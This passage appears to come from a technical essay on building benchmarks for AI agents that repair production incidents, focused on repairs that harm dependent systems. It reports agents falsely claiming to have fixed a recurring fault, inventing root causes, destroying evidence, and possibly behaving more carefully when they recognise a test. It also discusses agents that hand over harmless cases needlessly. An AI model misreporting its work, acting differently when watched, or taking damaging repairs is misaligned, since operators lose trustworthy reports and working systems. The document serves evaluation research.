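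Wrong labels distort an agent's score. If 10% of the bronze labels are wrong, an agent that always chooses the right repair will score only 90%, and an agent that makes the same mistakes as the labelling rules will score higher than it should. Google therefore picks a varied sample of incidents for experts to check and uses the results to calibrate the silver labels. On-call engineers supply gold labels as part of their normal work. When they declare an incident mitigated, the software suggests an exact description of the repair, which they accept, correct or reject.

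Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades each investigation against the human timeline, and a fixed program grades the repair. The repair counts as correct only if it matches the gold label in every detail, such as the program and version to restore, so an agent that merely recommends a rollback gets no credit.

### Why agreement with the responder doesn't measure safety

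Exact matching is a good test of whether an agent can specify a complete repair, but a poor test of whether the repair is safe, because an engineer confirms the label once the incident is over. If the repair was an afternoon restart of the shop's database, the gold label will already list the restart as correct when the billing run fails hours later.

Scoring an agent by its agreement with the engineer's action is especially misleading for the incidents that matter most here, in which someone's action harmed a dependent system. An agent that copied the engineer in the S3 outage would get full marks for removing the index servers.

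Agreement with the label also doesn't separate careful agents from lucky ones. If an engineer phoned the billing team before restarting the database, the call won't appear in the chat or the commands, so an agent that restarts the database without asking anyone gets the same grade as one that asks first. A more careful agent that pauses billing first may fail because its steps differ from the label.

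Qi and colleagues instead compare each proposal with a list of valid repairs. This is fairer than requiring a match with a single human action, but whoever writes the list still has to anticipate every safe repair. A fixed list also can't easily account for a restart that is safe at noon but harmful at midnight.

### Public reports and recorded incidents

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) releases 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Microsoft Azure and Google Workspace as a dataset for testing language models. Of these, 832 describe how engineers ended the incident. The dataset has separate fields for the cause, impact, repair and timeline, but none for components that the repair harmed.

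In these tests, a model receives an incident's title and a short summary, then generates the likely cause and repair. The main scores measure how closely its text resembles the engineers' text, which is an even weaker test than exact matching. In one incident, a configuration change to a load balancer stopped customers from attaching files to support cases, and Google's engineers disabled attachments and rolled back the change. One model's answer gave the cause as an unspecified "backend service, API, or database" and the repair as finding the cause and fixing it. The answer still scored well because it repeated the symptoms and used stock phrases.

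The researchers also checked repairs for 125 incidents by hand. GPT-4.1 was right in 49 and Qwen3-32B in 28. But the two models had nearly the same average across the five sources on the score meant to capture similarity of meaning, at 77.8 and 78.0 out of 100, so an operator who relied on that score would have missed how much more often GPT-4.1 was right.

Unlike most collections, ORCA-bench includes tasks in which nothing is wrong. Fu and colleagues report 195 of these and 884 with an incident, so the correct answer is to change nothing in 18% of cases. The weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports. If such a model had permission to make changes, it might "repair" a healthy component. ORCA-bench can't measure that damage because its agents only read recorded data.

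Replays of old incidents have the same limit. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigating agent at Meta that is tested with the original alert and the saved responses of its tools, so two versions of the agent can work from the same evidence. Saved responses are enough for Diviner because it only investigates and leaves repairs to people. But if an agent restarted a database during a replay, no saved response would show what happened next. A benchmark of dependency checking therefore needs a running system.

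### A construction in five steps

A benchmark author could combine parts of these methods as follows:

1. Choose post-mortems that name both the action and the dependent it harmed.
2. Build a small running system that contains this dependency.
3. Give the agent a dependency record that is complete, stale, gapped or wrong.
4. Add a twin of each case in which acting at once is right.
5. Score what happened to the system, whatever the agent wrote about it.

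Screening the reports for detail will eliminate most of them. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) started with 343 public reports and had 289 after removing duplicates. Only 90 of those described the system, failure, timeline and symptoms in enough detail. A dependency benchmark would probably keep fewer, because it also needs reports that identify the action and the dependent system it harmed. The PocketOS deletion would qualify, but the Kiro outage would not, because neither side names a dependent system that was harmed. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), an open dataset drawn from 27 sources, can help test builders find more outages. It includes users' failure reports as well as operators' status pages, so test builders can check an operator's account of when an outage began and ended.

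A useful method for the second step comes from Iakovlev and colleagues, who use a language model to turn each report into an "incident model" that lists the components, the links between them, the log messages each component writes and the phases of the failure. Reports leave out many of these details, so the language model fills them in, but only for the part of the system needed to explain the failure. Programs and a second round of language-model checks compare the result with the report and send it back for revision if they find a fault. When the researchers planted errors in finished material, the language-model checks caught 98% of them.

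Their method produces log files that average 56,000 entries. An agent can read a log file but can't restart anything in it, so the benchmark author would have to turn the incident model into running programs. For the shop, a database, a checkout service, a reporting service and a billing job would be enough. The author should then carry out the harmful repair to confirm that the dependent program fails. If the harm comes at midnight, the test system also needs a clock that the author can move forward.

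### Four records and a twin

Suppose the shop's database is slow at 3 p.m., during a month-end billing run. A restart would clear the fault but ruin the run. The agent receives one of four dependency records, and the fault and the alert are the same in every case.

| Record | Dependents of the database that it lists | Where the agent can find the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Checkout, reporting, billing | In the record |
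| Stale | Checkout, reporting, and an old billing service that the shop has retired | The date of the entry and the list of running programs |
| Gapped | Checkout, reporting | The database's open connections |
| Wrong | Checkout, reporting, with billing listed under another database | Billing's own settings |

Each error must leave some evidence that the agent can find. If the agent has no way to discover the billing run, a careful agent will do no better than a careless one.

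In some runs, the lookup should time out. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can mistake a failed query for proof that a symptom is absent. An agent would make the same mistake if it treated a timeout as an empty list of dependents before a restart.

Changing only the record shows whether the agent uses it, as in the training test described earlier. If the agent protects billing only when the record is complete, it reads the record without checking it.

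The twin has the same alert and fault, but the billing run finished an hour ago, so the restart is harmless and each minute spent waiting for an engineer prolongs the outage. The alert must not reveal which version the agent is in, but a quick look at the open connections should. The test's author can make some twins more urgent, for example by adding a disk that is about to fill up. A few cases without a fault, like those in ORCA-bench, would show whether being called is enough to make the agent restart the database.

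### Scoring the system

After the agent stops, the grading program keeps customer traffic flowing, moves the clock past the next run of every scheduled job and checks which components still work. It also compares the system with its earlier state, as Ji and colleagues do in UnderSpecBench, to find changes the repair did not require.

The grading program itself needs testing. For every task in Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. A dependency benchmark also needs checks that the harmful repair fails and that doing nothing passes when there is no fault.

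A separate experiment by Fu and colleagues shows why the grade shouldn't depend on the agent's own report. They set up a database fault that returned about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tried a test write that happened to succeed before the fault came back. The checks on the system marked all 11 runs as failures.

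Language-model judges would be a poor substitute for such checks because their results vary too much with the choice of judge to establish whether an agent is safe. When Fu and colleagues asked four models to look for signs of cheating in the same 2,272 runs, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% of them and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%.

The benchmark should report five measures separately.

| Measure | How to count it |
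|---|---|
| Relevant lookup | Share of runs in which the agent checks who uses the target before its first change |
| Harm to dependents | Number of healthy components that fail after the repair, including jobs that run later |
| Gaps reported | Share of planted gaps that the agent names, and number of gaps it reports that don't exist |
| Needless handovers | Share of harmless twins that the agent hands over |
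| Time | Minutes from the alert to full recovery, including any wait for an engineer |

Several actions can count as a relevant lookup. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis on replayed incidents, accepts alternative sets of evidence for the same fact and doesn't require a fixed sequence of commands. By the same principle, a test could accept reading the dependency graph, listing the open connections or asking the database team. According to Fu and colleagues, *Cloud-OpsBench* reports that root-cause accuracy was 76% but the evidence for the diagnosis was complete in only 38% of cases. Grading only the final answer would have missed this gap. Likewise, grading a restart only by whether it caused harm can miss that the agent never checked for dependencies.

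The agent's first change is also harder to identify than it seems. In the *InfraBench* (2026) infrastructure tasks, 13 of 18 agent configurations destroyed evidence at least once while diagnosing a fault. They opened a SQLite database before saving its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes. Opening the database can discard data needed for recovery. The grading program should therefore identify the first change by its effect on the system, even if the command looks like a harmless read.

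### Why the mix of cases matters

An operator who wants a single score can assign a penalty to each outcome. Here, harm to a dependent carries a penalty of 20 and a handover a penalty of 1, the same ratio as the $200,000 loss and $10,000 handover in the earlier example. For simplicity, delays carry no penalty. One agent looks up dependents first and hands over whenever it sees a warning. It catches 70% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases.

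Suppose the benchmark has 100 cases, 40 of them dangerous, and an agent gets 1 penalty point for each case it hands over and 20 for each dangerous case it misses. The agent hands over 28 of the dangerous cases, misses the other 12, and hands over 6 of the 60 safe cases. Its total penalty is 28 + 240 + 6 = 274. An agent that always hands over would get 100, and one that acts on every case without checking would get 800.

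On the operator's real system, perhaps 4 repairs in 100 are dangerous. At that rate, the agent that looks first averages 2.8 correct handovers, 1.2 missed dangers and 9.6 needless handovers per 100 repairs.

| Agent | Cost with 40 dangers in 100 cases | Cost with 4 dangers in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always hands over | 100 | 100 |
| Acts blind | 800 | 80 |
| Looks first | 274 | 36.4 |

The agent that always hands over has the best score in the benchmark and the worst on the real system, although no agent has changed its behaviour. With $d$ dangers in 100 cases, acting blind costs $20d$, and looking first costs

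$$d\,(0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 20) + (100 - d) \times 0.1 = 10 + 6.6d$$

Looking first therefore has the lowest expected loss of the three options if between about 0.75% and 13.6% of cases are dangerous. The limits in the earlier example were 1.5% and about 12% because that calculation also included the two-minute delay.

The benchmark total can penalise good judgement. If 40 of the 100 benchmark cases are dangerous, a clean lookup still leaves an 18% risk of harm and an expected loss of 3.6, so the agent should hand over. If only 4 in 100 are dangerous, as in the real system, the remaining risk is 1.4% and the expected loss is 0.27, so the agent should act. An agent that behaves correctly for the real system will therefore score lower on the benchmark than one that has guessed how many of the benchmark cases are dangerous.

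A benchmark with only 4 dangerous cases would avoid this problem, but it would give a very poor estimate of how many dangers an agent catches. Even with 40, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 84%. It is better to include many dangerous cases, publish the average cost for dangerous and safe cases separately, and let each operator combine them:

$$\text{Cost per repair} = p\,C_{\text{danger}} + (1 - p)\,C_{\text{safe}}$$

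Here $p$ is the share of the operator's own repairs that are dangerous. For the agent that looks first, $C_{\text{danger}}$ is 6.7 and $C_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.1. Given the uncertainty about the 70%, this agent's cost on the real system is between 26 and 47 per 100 repairs, which is still lower than either alternative's.

### When the agent already knows the outage

Public post-mortems may be in a model's training data. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their models scored too low to have relied much on memorization. A model with a low average score could still have memorized a few famous outages, though, and those tend to have the detailed reports that a dependency benchmark needs.

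The benchmark author can make memories of the original incident useless by changing the case. If the original outage hit billing, the rebuilt one can hit reporting, with new names for all the components. An agent that relies on memory will then protect the wrong service and also hand over the harmless twin. Fu and colleagues took similar precautions by putting new faults into public applications and blocking access to websites that host the applications' code. Benchmark authors can also keep adding recent incidents, as Google does, and compare scores on outages from before and after the end of a model's training data.

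Answers can also leak through the material given to the agent during the test. Tran and colleagues had two people label each report and removed sentences that gave away the cause or the repair. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the labellers' agreement on the main text fields was about 0.9 for Azure and the two Google sources, but about 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. Some clues may have survived, since GitHub and Atlassian account for 60% of the reports.

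A dependency graph can leak the answer too. After an outage, engineers often add the link they had missed, so an agent with today's graph would see a danger that the original responders could not. Ghosh and colleagues withhold later conclusions and discussions from their replays and use the versions of the configuration, tools and stored knowledge from the time of the incident. A dependency benchmark should also use the graph from that time.

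### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test of hidden dependencies may look for them more carefully than it would in real use. Research cited by Fu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a test as more test-like than a real task about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fu and colleagues therefore used realistic applications and removed signs of a test from their instructions.

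Traps are harder for the agent to anticipate when the benchmark also includes ordinary repairs, harmless versions of the trap cases and cases without a fault. The operator should also use logs from real incidents to check whether the agent behaves the same way outside the benchmark. If it looks up dependents before 95% of its repairs in the benchmark but before only 40% on the live system, the benchmark overstates how careful it is. This comparison works only for similar kinds of repair, because an agent has less reason to look up dependents before restarting a test server than before repairing a shared system.

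### What reports leave out

Operators choose what to disclose about their incidents. Tran and colleagues considered nine sources and rejected three because most of the reports in those three lacked detail about causes and repairs. They also rejected AWS, whose reports were thorough, because it had published only 17. A dependency benchmark should include the AWS reports, because 17 reports that trace how harm spread are more useful than hundreds that state only that engineers rolled back a change.

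Even good incident reports leave gaps that the test author has to fill with invented components and links. The test author should mark each detail as reported or invented and build several versions of the case with different inventions. If an agent protects billing in one version but breaks it in another, its result depends partly on the invented details, and the test author should report how much the results vary between versions.

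Operators can avoid much of this guesswork by building tests from their own incidents, whose timelines also include repairs that harmed nobody. But they have to save the evidence in time, because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, measurements expire and nobody can recover evidence that was never saved. For a dependency benchmark, the most important evidence is a copy of the dependency record from the moment the alert fired, together with the database's open connections. Without that copy, nobody can later establish what a careful agent could have known.
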